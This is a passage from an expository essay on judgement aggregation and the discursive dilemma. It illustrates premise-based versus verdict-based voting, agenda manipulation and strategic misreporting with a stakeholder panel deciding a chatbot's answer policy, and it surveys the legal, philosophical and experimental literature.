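# Composition consistency and the discursive dilemma: combining stakeholder judgements on linked sub-questions

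## Linked questions, separate votes and how they come to contradict each other

Judgement aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' answers to connected questions into one set of answers. *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples that include a hiring committee assessing a candidate's teaching and research, and a city council that must decide on a bridge and give its reasons. In such cases the final decision depends on the answers to smaller questions, and two people can vote the same way on the decision while disagreeing on all of the smaller questions.

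A company that consults people about how its AI model should behave faces decisions like this. Suppose it asks three stakeholders whether its chatbot should answer a certain kind of request, such as how to open a common type of lock without the key. All three agree that the model should answer if and only if the requester plausibly has a legitimate purpose (p) and the answer adds little to what is already public (q). If r is the decision to answer, the rule is r ↔ (p ∧ q).

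| | p: legitimate purpose | q: adds little to what is public | r: the model should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Stakeholder 2 | yes | no | no |
| Stakeholder 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each stakeholder's answers follow the rule, but the answers in the majority row break it. If the company published the majority view on every question, it would be telling its users that the purpose is legitimate, that the information is already public, that these two conditions are enough for the model to comply, and that the model will refuse. This is the discursive dilemma, in which the majority views on separate questions form a contradictory set although each voter is consistent. Lawyers call the courtroom form the doctrinal paradox.

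The votes contradict each other because different majorities accept p and q. Stakeholders 1 and 2 accept p, stakeholders 1 and 3 accept q, and only stakeholder 1 accepts both. Any two majorities of the same group must share at least one member, but the shared members need not form a majority. If a fraction *a* of the group accepts p and a fraction *b* accepts q, the fraction accepting both can be as low as *a* + *b* − 1, which here is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3.

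By the same arithmetic, if more than three quarters of a group accept p and more than three quarters accept q, fewer than half reject p or q, so a majority must accept r and the votes cannot contradict each other. With more conditions, the majorities must be larger to guarantee this. If there are three conditions and 80 per cent accept each, a different fifth of the group could reject each one, and 60 per cent would then vote against the verdict. How often real groups contradict themselves in this way depends on how opinions are spread among their members. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, worked out when the chance fades as a group grows and when it does not.

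### Terms

An *agenda* is the list of every question the group must answer, here p, q and r. The answers to the *sub-questions* (premises), p and q, help determine the final decision, r, which is called the *verdict* (conclusion). A *judgement set* is one person's, or the group's, answers to every question on the agenda. Three yes/no questions allow eight combinations, and the rule permits four of them: yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no, no-yes-no and no-no-no. The stakeholders hold three of the permitted sets, but the majority answers together form a forbidden one.

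*Question-by-question voting* is any procedure in which the group's answer to a question depends only on members' answers to that question. This condition is called *independence* in the formal literature. Taking separate majority votes on p, q and r satisfies it and produces the result in the table.

A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the sub-questions or only on the verdict. Under the *premise-based procedure*, it votes on the sub-questions and derives the verdict by logic. The stakeholders accept both p and q, so the model answers. Under the *verdict-based procedure* (called conclusion-based in most of the literature), each member works out a verdict privately and the group votes on the verdicts. The stakeholders then vote two to one for the model to refuse, so the same three people's opinions lead to opposite policies under the two procedures.

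The premise-based procedure gives the company a full judgement set, so it can explain its policy, but two of the three stakeholders think that policy is wrong. The verdict-based procedure yields a refusal and no position on p or q, and filling in those positions by majority vote brings back the contradiction. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, thinks the clash deserves to be called a paradox only because there is a solid argument for each procedure. Voting on verdicts respects each member's own reasoning through to its conclusion, while voting on sub-questions makes the group base its decision on the same type of reasons that its members use.

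Some voters are *verdict-oriented* and care only about the final decision, while others are *reason-oriented* and care about the group's answer to each sub-question. Stakeholder 2, for example, accepts p, rejects q and therefore wants the model to refuse. Under the premise-based procedure, her honest answers lead to a policy of answering. If she falsely rejects p, the majority for p disappears and the group must refuse. She gains from this if she is verdict-oriented, but loses if she is reason-oriented, because the group now rejects something she believes. Stakeholder 3 could do the same by falsely rejecting q. Verdict-oriented voters cannot gain this way under the verdict-based procedure, because they vote only on the final decision.

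### Where the problem came from

The logic is older than the courtroom examples that made it famous. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can rank candidates in a circle. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud later pointed out that Condorcet had broken each ranking into yes/no judgements and taken a majority on each. Suppose three voters rank options A, B and C, and each is asked whether B is better than A, whether C is better than B, and whether C is better than A. A voter who puts B above A and C above B has to put C above A, much as a stakeholder who accepts p and q has to accept r. Voters with the rankings C-B-A, B-A-C and A-C-B (best option first) answer yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no and no-yes-no, the same pattern as in the stakeholders' table. The majorities therefore put B above A, C above B and A above C. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes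 in Aggregation Theory*, uses this similarity to define a paradox generally as any case where every individual satisfies some constraint and the collective result violates it.

Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, saw that such contradictions do not depend on preferences. He adapted an example of Condorcet's in which 60 voters produce majorities of 42 to 18, 35 to 25 and 33 to 27 for three judgements that cannot all hold. He noted that no voter belongs to all three majorities, which must be so if each voter is consistent. The paper was prompted by the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof, published the year before, that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Monjardet, in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, recounts that Arrow lectured in June 1952 at the Paris institute where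 Guilbaud was an assistant head. English-speaking readers mostly cited Guilbaud's paper for one formula about the frequency of voting cycles, but it also contains an impossibility theorem for linked judgements. *Guilbaud's 1952 theorem on the logical problem of aggregation* reconstructs the proof of that theorem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions early legal versions of the problem by the mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921 (Grandi dates Vacca's work to 1922). The research field began later, when two American law professors asked what changes when judges sit in panels.

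In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) began by distinguishing judgements from preferences. Three children voting on whether to see a film or play miniature golf express preferences, and they can disagree without any of them being wrong. When three race stewards rule on whether one jockey improperly cut off another, they make judgements, so if they disagree, at least one is mistaken. Whether a requester plausibly has a legitimate purpose looks more like the stewards' question, so it makes sense to ask later which procedure gets the answer right.

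Near the end of the article, Kornhauser and Sager discuss an appeal against a criminal conviction. The defendant argues that the police coerced his confession and that the jury was improperly selected. Either ground is enough for reversal. One judge accepts only the argument about the confession, another only the one about the jury, and a third accepts neither. Voting issue by issue, the panel rejects both grounds by two to one and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges would have reversed it if deciding alone. The linking rule here is "or", whereas the stakeholders' rule is "and", and separate votes block a decision that a majority favours. Kornhauser and Sager found the outcome unfair to the defendant but saw some merit in it, because a court that insists on agreement about the ground is more likely to treat similar cases alike. Mongin maintains that the doctrinal paradox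 is not in this article and first occurs in a paper that Kornhauser published alone in 1992. That is hard to reconcile with the appeal example, though he is right that the paradox became a central topic only afterwards.

The standard example dates from around the time of Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). A defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and three judges divide exactly as the three stakeholders do. Kornhauser and Sager proposed a "metavote", in which the judges discuss matters such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome matters more than the rationale, and then vote on which method to use. This helps only if the judges are thinking about methods. Judges who care most about the verdict and already know where their colleagues stand will vote for whichever method delivers the verdict they want, so in the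 stakeholder example the metavote would come out two to one for the verdict-based procedure and the model would refuse. The problem also arises in real courts. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) gives the example of *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case in which the doctrine required the Court to revisit a trial if the defendant's confession was coerced and had also affected the outcome.

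In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond the courts. He argued that it threatens any body that has to give reasons for what it does, from regulators and review panels to political parties and churches, and named it the "discursive dilemma". A year later he and Christian List reformulated it by having the group vote on the linking rule too. In the stakeholder table this adds a fourth column, "r if and only if p and q", in which everyone says yes. The group accepts p, q and the rule but rejects r, and these four positions are inconsistent whether or not anyone has labelled some questions as premises and another as the conclusion. This formulation let List and Pettit prove a general theorem that no procedure meeting a few modest conditions always avoids such contradictions.

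Most later writers treat the two names as interchangeable, but Mongin, with some reason, distinguishes them. In Kornhauser and Sager's version, two methods of deciding give different results, whereas in List and Pettit's version, a single collective judgement set is inconsistent. Mongin doubts that a court votes on a legal doctrine in the way it votes on whether a contract existed, because a doctrine may be closer to a command than to a claim that could be true or false. The same doubt applies to the chatbot, since the company may well write the rule itself and consult outsiders only on p and q. In that case, the stakeholders were given the fourth column and did not vote on it.

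### Numbers in place of yes and no

The same contradictions can arise when the answers are numbers rather than yes or no. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe a panel of three experts who forecast a country's productivity (output per worker), employment and gross domestic product (GDP). All three accept that GDP equals productivity multiplied by employment, and each expert's own figures satisfy this equation.

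| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

If the panel takes the median (the middle estimate) on each question, it forecasts a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, but its medians for productivity and employment multiply to 2,756 billion. Averages also conflict. The average forecasts for productivity and employment imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, while the average GDP forecast is about 3,016 billion. The panel faces the same choice as the stakeholders. It can aggregate the inputs and calculate GDP from them, or aggregate the GDP forecasts directly, and the two methods give different numbers.

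The resemblance is exact for the median. If we write yes as 1 and no as 0, the chatbot rule becomes r = p × q, just as GDP is the product of its two factors. The majority answer among three people is then the median of their answers. The stakeholders' medians are 1 for p, 1 for q and 0 for r, which breaks the rule because 1 × 1 = 1.

Averages go wrong for a different reason. The average of a set of products equals the product of the averages only when the two factors are uncorrelated across the experts. In this panel, the expert who forecasts by far the most workers also forecasts the lowest productivity, which pulls the average GDP forecast below the product of the other two averages. If the identity were a sum instead of a product, separate averages would always satisfy it, but separate medians still might not.

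The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot gave the same warning about averages in 1843, when statisticians were fond of describing an "average man" by his average height, weight and so on. He concluded that a man put together in this way might be impossible. Guilbaud illustrates this with four right-angled triangles whose average sides are 7½, 12 and 15. No right-angled triangle has those sides, because 7½² + 12² is 200¼ and 15² is 225.

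To cover all these cases at once, Dietrich and List describe an aggregation problem by its questions, the values each answer can take, and the combinations of answers that count as consistent. Their model allows disagreement about the link itself. In one of their examples, three experts judge whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain concentration by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and whether it will be ice-free. The majorities say yes, yes and no. One expert rejects the conditional claim, so the experts disagree about the link as well as the two predictions it connects. Similarly, if one of the three people in the stakeholder example thought that a legitimate purpose was enough by itself, the group could add the question of which rule to apply to its agenda.

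### Two demands that are easy to confuse

A group might want the verdict it derives from separate votes on p and q to match the verdict it would reach by voting on r directly. The example of the three stakeholders shows that majority voting can fail to meet this requirement when a rule links the questions. Composition consistency sounds similar, but it applies to rules for choosing among options that voters rank. It requires the winners to be the same whether the rule is applied to all the options at once, or first to groups of options that every voter ranks next to one another and then within each winning group.

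## The case for deciding each sub-question and deriving the verdict

The main argument for the premise-based procedure concerns accountability. *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001) starts from the republican idea that people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives arbitrarily. Governments and employers do interfere, so the people affected must be able to learn the reasons for a decision, dispute those reasons and expect a fair hearing. This works only if the group's reasons support its decisions.

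Pettit's example is a worker-owned company. The workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution, and they agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious and the protection would work. Three workers divide exactly as the three stakeholders did over the chatbot. If they vote directly on the pay rise, they keep it, even though one majority thinks the danger is serious and another thinks the protection would work. An outsider who points this out can't change the decision, because those majority views had no bearing on it. Pettit says that such a group is not "conversable", meaning that nobody can rely on its stated views or hold it to them. He compares it to a person who thinks he should get a car, thinks a Volvo is the best car for him, and decides against a Volvo.

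Members could instead explain themselves individually, as judges do when they write separate opinions. Pettit replies that a group outlasts its members and often has too many to question. His best answer is that a direct vote on the verdict depends partly on whether the same people make up both majorities. The company could not offer that as a reason to a disappointed user. Suppose stakeholder 2 accepted both p and q, and stakeholder 3 rejected both. The counts on p and q would still be two to one, but the direct vote on r would switch to two to one in favour of answering.

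Pettit has in mind groups that must apply set criteria, such as appointment committees, and groups that want a common justification for what they do. He thinks other groups will face the problem too, because their past decisions limit what they can consistently decide later. A party that has promised lower taxes and more spending in some areas has limited what it can consistently say about the rest of the budget. Courts depend on reusing earlier answers, and so would the company. If the panel decides that a way of opening locks is already public knowledge, the company can apply that answer to the next person who asks about it for a different purpose. If the panel only decides to refuse, the company has no such answer to reuse. Pettit exempts large electorates, because their members rarely agree on criteria, and a survey of thousands of users with no agreed rule would be exempt for the same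 reason.

He also discusses a case that looks bad for his view, based on Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal. Two of three judges favour a retrial, but on different grounds, so each ground gets only one vote and fails. Pettit agrees that denying the retrial seems wrong. He suggests that the judges could revise a vote on one of the grounds, treat "at least one ground holds" as a single question, or dismiss a ground only if all of them reject it. But the single question is in effect a vote on the verdict, and revising a ground to fit the verdict means reasoning backwards. Pettit accepts backward reasoning because what matters to him is that the group's reasons and verdict fit together. His argument therefore gives the premise-based procedure less support than it first seems to, since other methods also produce a consistent set of answers. In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen defends a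 deliberative procedure for the same problem, arguing that it encourages members to share information and leads to the outcomes they find most acceptable.

### What the procedure guarantees

Dietrich and List describe the procedure for numerical as well as yes/no answers. The group picks some questions as premises, takes the median answer to each and calculates the rest. They point out that the resulting judgements are always consistent, and that nobody can move the group's answer on a premise closer to her own by misreporting. An expert who thinks the median is too low has already given a figure above it, so exaggerating that figure does not change the median. This protection covers only the premises, so Stakeholder 2 can still get the refusal she wants by falsely rejecting p.

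The guarantee of consistency also depends on choosing premises that do not constrain one another. If the stakeholders vote on p, q, r and the linking rule as four premises, the original contradiction returns. Dietrich and Mongin (2010) show in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* that if the group instead votes on p, q and r and derives the linking rule, its answers are consistent but can contradict a unanimous view. Majorities accept p and q but reject r, so the group has to conclude that the rule is false, although all three members accept it.

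Dietrich and Mongin study when a group can avoid this. They allow any part of the agenda to serve as premises, and define the premise-based approach by two conditions. The group's answer to each premise must depend only on members' answers to that premise, and the group must accept any premise that all its members accept. They keep only one requirement from the verdict-based approach, that the group follow its members on the remaining questions when the members are unanimous. This is much weaker than requiring the group to follow the majority on the verdict, so a conflict with it is more serious.

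In the chatbot example, majority voting on p and q meets this demand. If both pass, at least one member accepted both, so the group cannot answer yes when every member says no. With three sub-questions, the group can answer yes even when every member says no.

### Overruling everyone

In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) imagines three judges in a negligence case. The defendant owes damages if and only if he had a duty to take care, behaved negligently and thereby caused the damage.

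| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Derived verdict | | | | yes |

Every condition passes two to one, so the panel awards damages that all three judges would deny. This breaks what economists call the Pareto principle, that a group should not choose an outcome when all its members prefer the same alternative. A journal could likewise accept a paper that one referee found invalid, another unoriginal and a third uninteresting.

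A higher threshold solves this case. If a verdict requires K conditions, the group can demand that more than 1 − 1/K of its members accept each one. Fewer than 1/K of them then reject any condition that passes, so if all K pass, at least one member accepts them all. With three conditions, the threshold is more than two thirds, which means all three judges on this panel or at least seven on a panel of nine. With ten conditions, it is more than 90 per cent.

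For more complicated rules, no threshold is enough. Suppose a chatbot should answer whenever at least two of four conditions hold. Nehring proves that any procedure that decides the four conditions separately will overrule everyone for some pattern of opinions, unless one person dictates the outcome. (With two out of three conditions, majority voting is safe.)

Dietrich and Mongin trace the problem to minimal contradictions, which are sets of claims that cannot all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. "Duty, negligence, causation, no damages" is such a set. Their main theorem applies to groups of three or more under three logical conditions. Some minimal contradiction must contain at least three premises, some minimal contradiction must become consistent when two of its premises are negated, and a chain of entailments, which can use other claims on the agenda at each step,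 must lead from every premise to every other. If a group then decides the premises separately, answers every question consistently and never overrides a unanimous judgement, one person must dictate the answers to the premises. If the premises also settle everything else, that person dictates everything. If any of the three conditions fails, the group can meet the same requirements without a dictator.

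If the judges take the legal rule as given, the chain is missing in the negligence case, because learning that the defendant had no duty never shows whether he was negligent. This allows the high threshold, which makes a condition harder to accept than to reject. But majority voting treats a claim and its denial alike, and Dietrich and Mongin show that the problem arises for such rules even without the chain.

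Nehring does not think that overruling everyone is always wrong. He describes two partners considering an investment that returns ten times their money if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the other gives them 10 and 90. Each therefore sees a 9 per cent chance of success and expects to lose money. If they average their estimates for each event, they get 50 per cent twice, which makes a 25 per cent chance of success and a good investment. Nehring thinks they should not invest. It is their money, each knows what the other believes, and neither expects a profit. (They could avoid the conflict here by taking the geometric mean, which gives 30 per cent for each event and 9 per cent for both. But he constructs a decision with six events in which no method that treats people alike and combines their estimates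 event by event can avoid it.)

He then supposes that the two are trustees investing for a child. Their preferences no longer matter in themselves, and their judgements serve only as evidence. If the events are independent, the estimates for each event contain all the relevant evidence, and it makes no difference which trustee was optimistic about which event. The trustees' agreement that the investment is bad adds no further evidence, so the group may reasonably overrule it.

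This is convincing for judges, who decide about other people's affairs, but a stakeholder panel is harder to classify. Outside experts advising on a chatbot resemble the trustees, while users who will have to live with the policy resemble the partners. The sub-questions also may not be independent. Someone who believes that hobbyists ask about well-known methods and burglars about obscure ones has evidence linking p to q that separate votes on p and q leave out.

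### Dividing the same decision differently

The derived verdict can also change when the group divides the decision differently. Suppose the company keeps p but replaces q with the question "do p and q have the same answer?" Anyone who knows the answer to p can work out the new question's answer from q's, and vice versa. The model should answer if and only if both p and the new question get a yes. The stakeholders' opinions are the same as before.

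| | p: legitimate purpose | Do p and q have the same answer? | r: the model should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Stakeholder 2 | yes | no | no |
| Stakeholder 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

The premise-based procedure now yields a refusal. In the table, the group accepts that the purpose is legitimate and denies that the answer adds little to what is public. If the company instead keeps q and replaces p, the procedure also yields a refusal, but the group accepts that the answer adds little and denies that the purpose is legitimate. This is awkward for Pettit, because the reasons the group would give its critics depend on how someone drafted the questions. A direct vote on r is two to one for refusal in every case.

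*Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder 2008) builds an example of this kind from a real debate. In 1991 the German parliament considered whether to move from Bonn to Berlin, whether to move the government there, and whether to keep the two in the same city. If Bonn and Berlin are the only options, the answers to any two of these questions settle the third, and it is hard to say which two are the basic ones.

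Whoever sets the agenda can influence the verdict by choosing which questions the group votes on. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) imagines the chair of a central bank who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that two of its three members disagree. He instead asks the board whether the economy will grow and whether growth would imply inflation. One member says yes to both. Another expects no growth but accepts the implication, and the third expects growth but denies the implication. Both claims pass two to one, and together they commit the board to the inflation forecast that most of its members reject.

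Dietrich defines three kinds of protection against such a chair. Under *basic* agenda-insensitivity, a question gets the same answer on every agenda that includes it. He proves that this requires question-by-question voting, with rules for larger agendas that fit the rules for smaller ones. *Full* agenda-insensitivity extends the protection to claims that the group's answers imply. The chatbot panel lacks it, since its answers imply r on one agenda and the denial of r on an equivalent one. *Focal* agenda-insensitivity protects only claims that every member accepts, explicitly or by implication. If the group adopts any judgement set that all its members share, focal agenda-insensitivity is equivalent to the group's judgement set always matching at least one member's.

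Majority voting on p and q passes the focal test when the number of voters is odd, because at least one voter always belongs to both majorities. The negligence panel fails the test because a chair would reverse a unanimous vote against damages by asking separately about duty, negligence and causation instead.

Full protection is impossible on any agenda with more than one question, unless one person dictates or the group gives the same answers whatever its members think. Basic protection, combined with respect for unanimous judgement sets, leads to dictatorship only on agendas with dense logical connections, such as those for ranking three or more options. Requiring both basic and focal protection leads to dictatorship on nearly every agenda with more than two questions. The exceptions are agendas whose questions form a scale, such as whether prices will rise by at most 1, 2 or 3 per cent.

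Cariani and colleagues reach a similar limit by requiring that a rule give equivalent results under every equivalent rewording. If the rule picked a judgement set that no voter held, a rewording could swap it with another set that no voter held, leaving every voter's answers unchanged. The result would then have to both change and stay the same, which is impossible, so the rule must always pick some voter's whole set. When all the voters hold different sets, the rule can only choose by whose set it is, so it cannot treat the voters equally. The swap requires enough possible sets, but three independent yes/no questions provide them for three voters, and ten for a thousand. A rule that may leave ties unbroken can treat voters equally, but if three stakeholders hold three different sets, choosing the most common set decides nothing.

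Defenders of the premise-based procedure can reply that some divisions are better than others. Whether p and q have the same answer is a poor candidate for a reason, because nobody can tell without first answering both. Many of the committees Pettit discusses also get their criteria from outside. Dietrich's (2015) *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* extends the premise-based rule to any order of priority among the questions. The extended rule lets the group's answer to each question depend on members' views about whatever is relevant to it, but someone still has to specify what is relevant. Dietrich and List think the choice of premises may cause no trouble when it is clear which variables depend on which, but they doubt that this is always clear for systems like the economy or the climate.

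Cariani and colleagues see no reason to expect a privileged division in every case, and the chatbot rule can be changed in less contrived ways than the one in the table. The company could split q into two conditions, that the method is already published and that the model's explanation would not make it much easier to use. Suppose one stakeholder accepts both, another rejects only the claim about publication, and a third rejects only the claim about ease of use. If they vote on q as a whole, it fails two to one, but if they vote on the halves separately, each passes two to one. Anyone who accepts q accepts both halves, so under majority voting, splitting a condition in this way can turn a refusal into permission but never the reverse.

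## The case for voting on the verdict directly

People who use the chatbot see only whether the model answers or refuses, not the panel's views on p and q. The simplest argument for the verdict-based procedure is that a majority of the panel should support what the model does. The premise-based procedure can fall far short of that. On a panel of 101 people, 51 could accept p and 51 could accept q while only one person accepts both. The model would then answer, although 100 of the 101 would think it should have refused. A direct majority vote on r can never produce a verdict that most of the panel rejects.

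Another argument is political. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, connect the verdict-based procedure with a "minimal liberal" idea that a group should decide together only what to do and leave its members' reasons private. For example, a stakeholder can object on religious grounds without putting those grounds to a vote.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1994) argued that courts and democracies depend on *incompletely theorised agreements*, in which people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the general theory behind it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some think humans have duties to nature, some think ecosystems depend on the species, and others think an obscure species may yield a medicine. Sunstein thinks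 judges especially need such agreements because they have many cases and little time, and must keep working with colleagues whose deepest commitments differ from their own.

Dietrich and List borrow his phrase to describe the verdict-based procedure, but it fits only loosely. Sunstein's judges usually agree on a narrow explanation as well as a result, and leave only the larger theory open. Whether a way of opening locks is already public is a narrow question, so a panel that takes no position on it leaves more open than he recommends. His argument works better when the sub-questions are about deep principles. Suppose a panel agrees that a chatbot should not help someone read a partner's private messages, but one member cares about privacy, another fears violence and a third is thinking of the duties of marriage. Voting on which reason is correct would start a quarrel without changing the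 refusal.

Sunstein (1995) adds in a later article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, that people who disagree about an abstraction tend to move to something more particular. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) applies this to public consultations on AI. He proposes that when a participant picks a principle, a language model should generate examples of how the principle applies, and the participant should mark the ones that match what she meant. Researchers could then look for people who chose different principles but decided similar cases the same way. Caputo has not tested the idea, and he notes that a language model may produce mostly typical cases and miss the disputed ones.

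A direct vote also spares the group from choosing its sub-questions. Splitting q in two or replacing it with an equivalent question can reverse the derived verdict, but has no effect on a vote on r. The members don't need a common rule either, so a stakeholder who thinks the requester's age matters can take it into account, although it appears in neither p nor q. Someone still has to word the question, however, and "should the model answer?" may get a different majority from "should the model answer with a safety warning?"

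### Who gains by misreporting

Under the premise-based procedure, stakeholder 2 can get the refusal she wants by falsely rejecting p. She doesn't need to know how the others will vote, because an extra no vote can never turn a refusal into an answer. If she cares only about the verdict, rejecting both sub-questions is always at least as good for her as any other vote. The same is true for stakeholder 3. Stakeholder 1 wants the model to answer and can do no better than honestly voting yes on both.

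| | Vote on p | Vote on q | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Stakeholder 2 | no (believes yes) | no | no |
| Stakeholder 3 | no | no (believes yes) | no |
| Majority | no | no | no |

The model refuses, just as it would after a direct vote. Dietrich and List prove that when the verdict requires all the conditions, or any one of them, the two procedures give the same verdict if every voter is verdict-oriented and votes in this way. This undercuts Pettit's argument that the premise-based procedure gives the group reasons that support its decisions. The company would announce that the purpose is not legitimate and that the answer adds too much to what is public, while a majority of its panel privately believed the opposite on each point.

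A procedure is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her judgements, so whether it is strategy-proof depends on what voters want. The premise-based procedure is strategy-proof for reason-oriented voters but not for verdict-oriented ones, whereas the verdict-based procedure is strategy-proof for both. Even a reason-oriented voter gains nothing from a false vote on the verdict, because the group takes no position on the reasons. The verdict-based procedure gives up collective answers on the reasons in return for this protection. Dietrich and List show that, on agendas like this one, any procedure that answers every question and meets a few mild conditions is open to manipulation unless one person dictates the outcome.

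They treat the mix of voters in a real group as an empirical question. Economists often assume that people care about outcomes, while supporters of deliberative democracy expect discussion to make people care about reasons. Members of a standing panel have some reason to care about p, because the company may reuse their answer. Users whom the company asks only once, about one policy, have much less reason to care about it.

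These results also assume that people want the group's answers to match their own judgements, at least on the questions they care about. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet, but wants the group to deny it because accepting it would raise her taxes. Similarly, a stakeholder who sells lock-picking tools might conclude that the agreed rule requires the model to refuse, but still vote for it to answer, and neither procedure can ensure that she votes honestly.

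### Which procedure people prefer

If most people felt one procedure was fairer, that would be a reason to use it. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon gave 1,092 people a story about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a position that required someone young and trilingual. Four of the seven thought she was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Participants saw the two procedures side by side and rated which they agreed with more on a five-point scale.

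Bonnefon varied two features of the story between groups. Either everybody or nobody wanted the new position, and for some participants he replaced "trilingual" with "having strong experience in team management", which is harder to combine with youth. When nobody wanted the position, 35 per cent of participants preferred separate votes if the criteria were easy to combine and 42 per cent if they were not. When everybody wanted it, the figures were 50 and 52 per cent. Some of the others chose the midpoint of the scale rather than the direct vote. Participants also tended to find the direct vote simpler, and those who did were much more likely to favour it, though people may call a procedure simple because they like it.

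Bonnefon then tested whether the same person would switch procedures. In the first of two experiments in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (2009), 260 people read seven evaluations of an employee and decided whether he was "competent and motivated". Later, they saw the same pattern of votes with the words "incompetent and unmotivated". With the positive words, 61 per cent gave the answer that follows from separate votes, compared with 45 per cent with the negative words. Another 244 people judged versions with "or" in place of "and", where a yes is harder to reach by separate votes. Of these, 57 per cent followed the direct vote when the words were positive and 44 per cent when they were negative.

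In all four versions, therefore, between 55 and 61 per cent chose the result that was kinder to the employee, whichever procedure led to it. Bonnefon suggests that the wording changes which mistake people want to avoid. When the question is whether someone is competent, a wrong "no" seems worse than a wrong "yes", but when it is whether someone is incompetent, a wrong "yes" seems worse. He could not tell whether participants deliberately chose a procedure to avoid the worse mistake. Everyone also saw the positive wording first, so the order may have influenced their choices.

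In his review of the evidence, *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, Bonnefon (2011) reports that many people in his pilot tests could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly, so some of the preference for direct votes may come from confusion. He also cites contrary evidence from studies of juries. Jurors who worked through the facts before the verdict were more satisfied, and in one study with mock juries this included members who disagreed with the decision. But those studies compared ways of holding a discussion, which can affect satisfaction whatever the voting rule.

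Some theorists think a majority is not enough to settle how a group evaluates an argument. They prefer rules under which the group never contradicts any of its members, so that everyone can defend the result. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) gave 400 people in the United States six stories about committees. In one, a virologist recommends that the government stock up on flu medicine. Six of the ten committee members think he has no financial interest in the companies that make it, and four think he does. Participants chose whether the committee should follow the majority and accept the recommendation, or declare itself undecided and postpone the decision.

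Across all the stories, 64 per cent of responses followed the majority. This rose to 68 per cent when the decision harmed nobody in particular and fell to 59 per cent when it did, as in a story about banning a football player for three games. Support was also weaker when the committee split six to four than when it split nine to one. Telling participants that every member would have to defend the decision, or share the blame for a mistake, made no detectable difference. These results modestly support majority decisions, but they do not favour voting directly on the verdict over voting separately on each point. In the flu story, the same six people form the majority on every point, so both procedures lead to the same verdict.

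People do not seem to have a settled view about which procedure is fairer. Bonnefon's participants were also judging strangers on paper, and he asked which procedure or argument they agreed with. Their answers are only a rough guide to what they would accept as fair if the decision affected them. A company would be wise to choose its procedure before it sees the votes, because afterwards people are likely to favour the one that gives the result they like. The experiments provide no evidence about which procedure is more accurate, because the stories did not establish whether the employee really was competent.

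### Reasons, and consistency over time

Pettit objected that a group that votes only on verdicts cannot give reasons, and that an outsider who finds a fault in its views cannot change its decision. The group can avoid much of this problem by collecting its members' reasons without voting on them. The company could publish that one stakeholder doubts the purpose and another thinks the answer adds too much. If a user then proves that he is a locksmith, stakeholder 3 has to accept p. Stakeholder 3 already accepts q, so their vote changes to yes and the model answers. In a large survey, the company could publish how many people rejected only p, only q or both, so a critic could see whether winning one argument would be enough to change the verdict.

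The company does have to ask for the reasons, because it can't infer them from the votes. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares how clinicians and a language model judged whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. When the model and a clinician agreed on the verdict, their reasons matched only about half the time. Another language model compared the reasons, so the figure is approximate. A developer who saw only that both had called an answer incomplete could easily add the wrong information to it.

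Consistency over time is harder. Suppose the panel votes directly on three requests, and its members' opinions stay the same throughout.

| Request | Who accepts p | Who accepts q | Who wants the model to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown person, disputed method | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | refuse |
| Proven locksmith, disputed method | all | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | answer |
| Unknown person, method printed on the packaging | 1 and 2 | all | 1 and 2 | answer |

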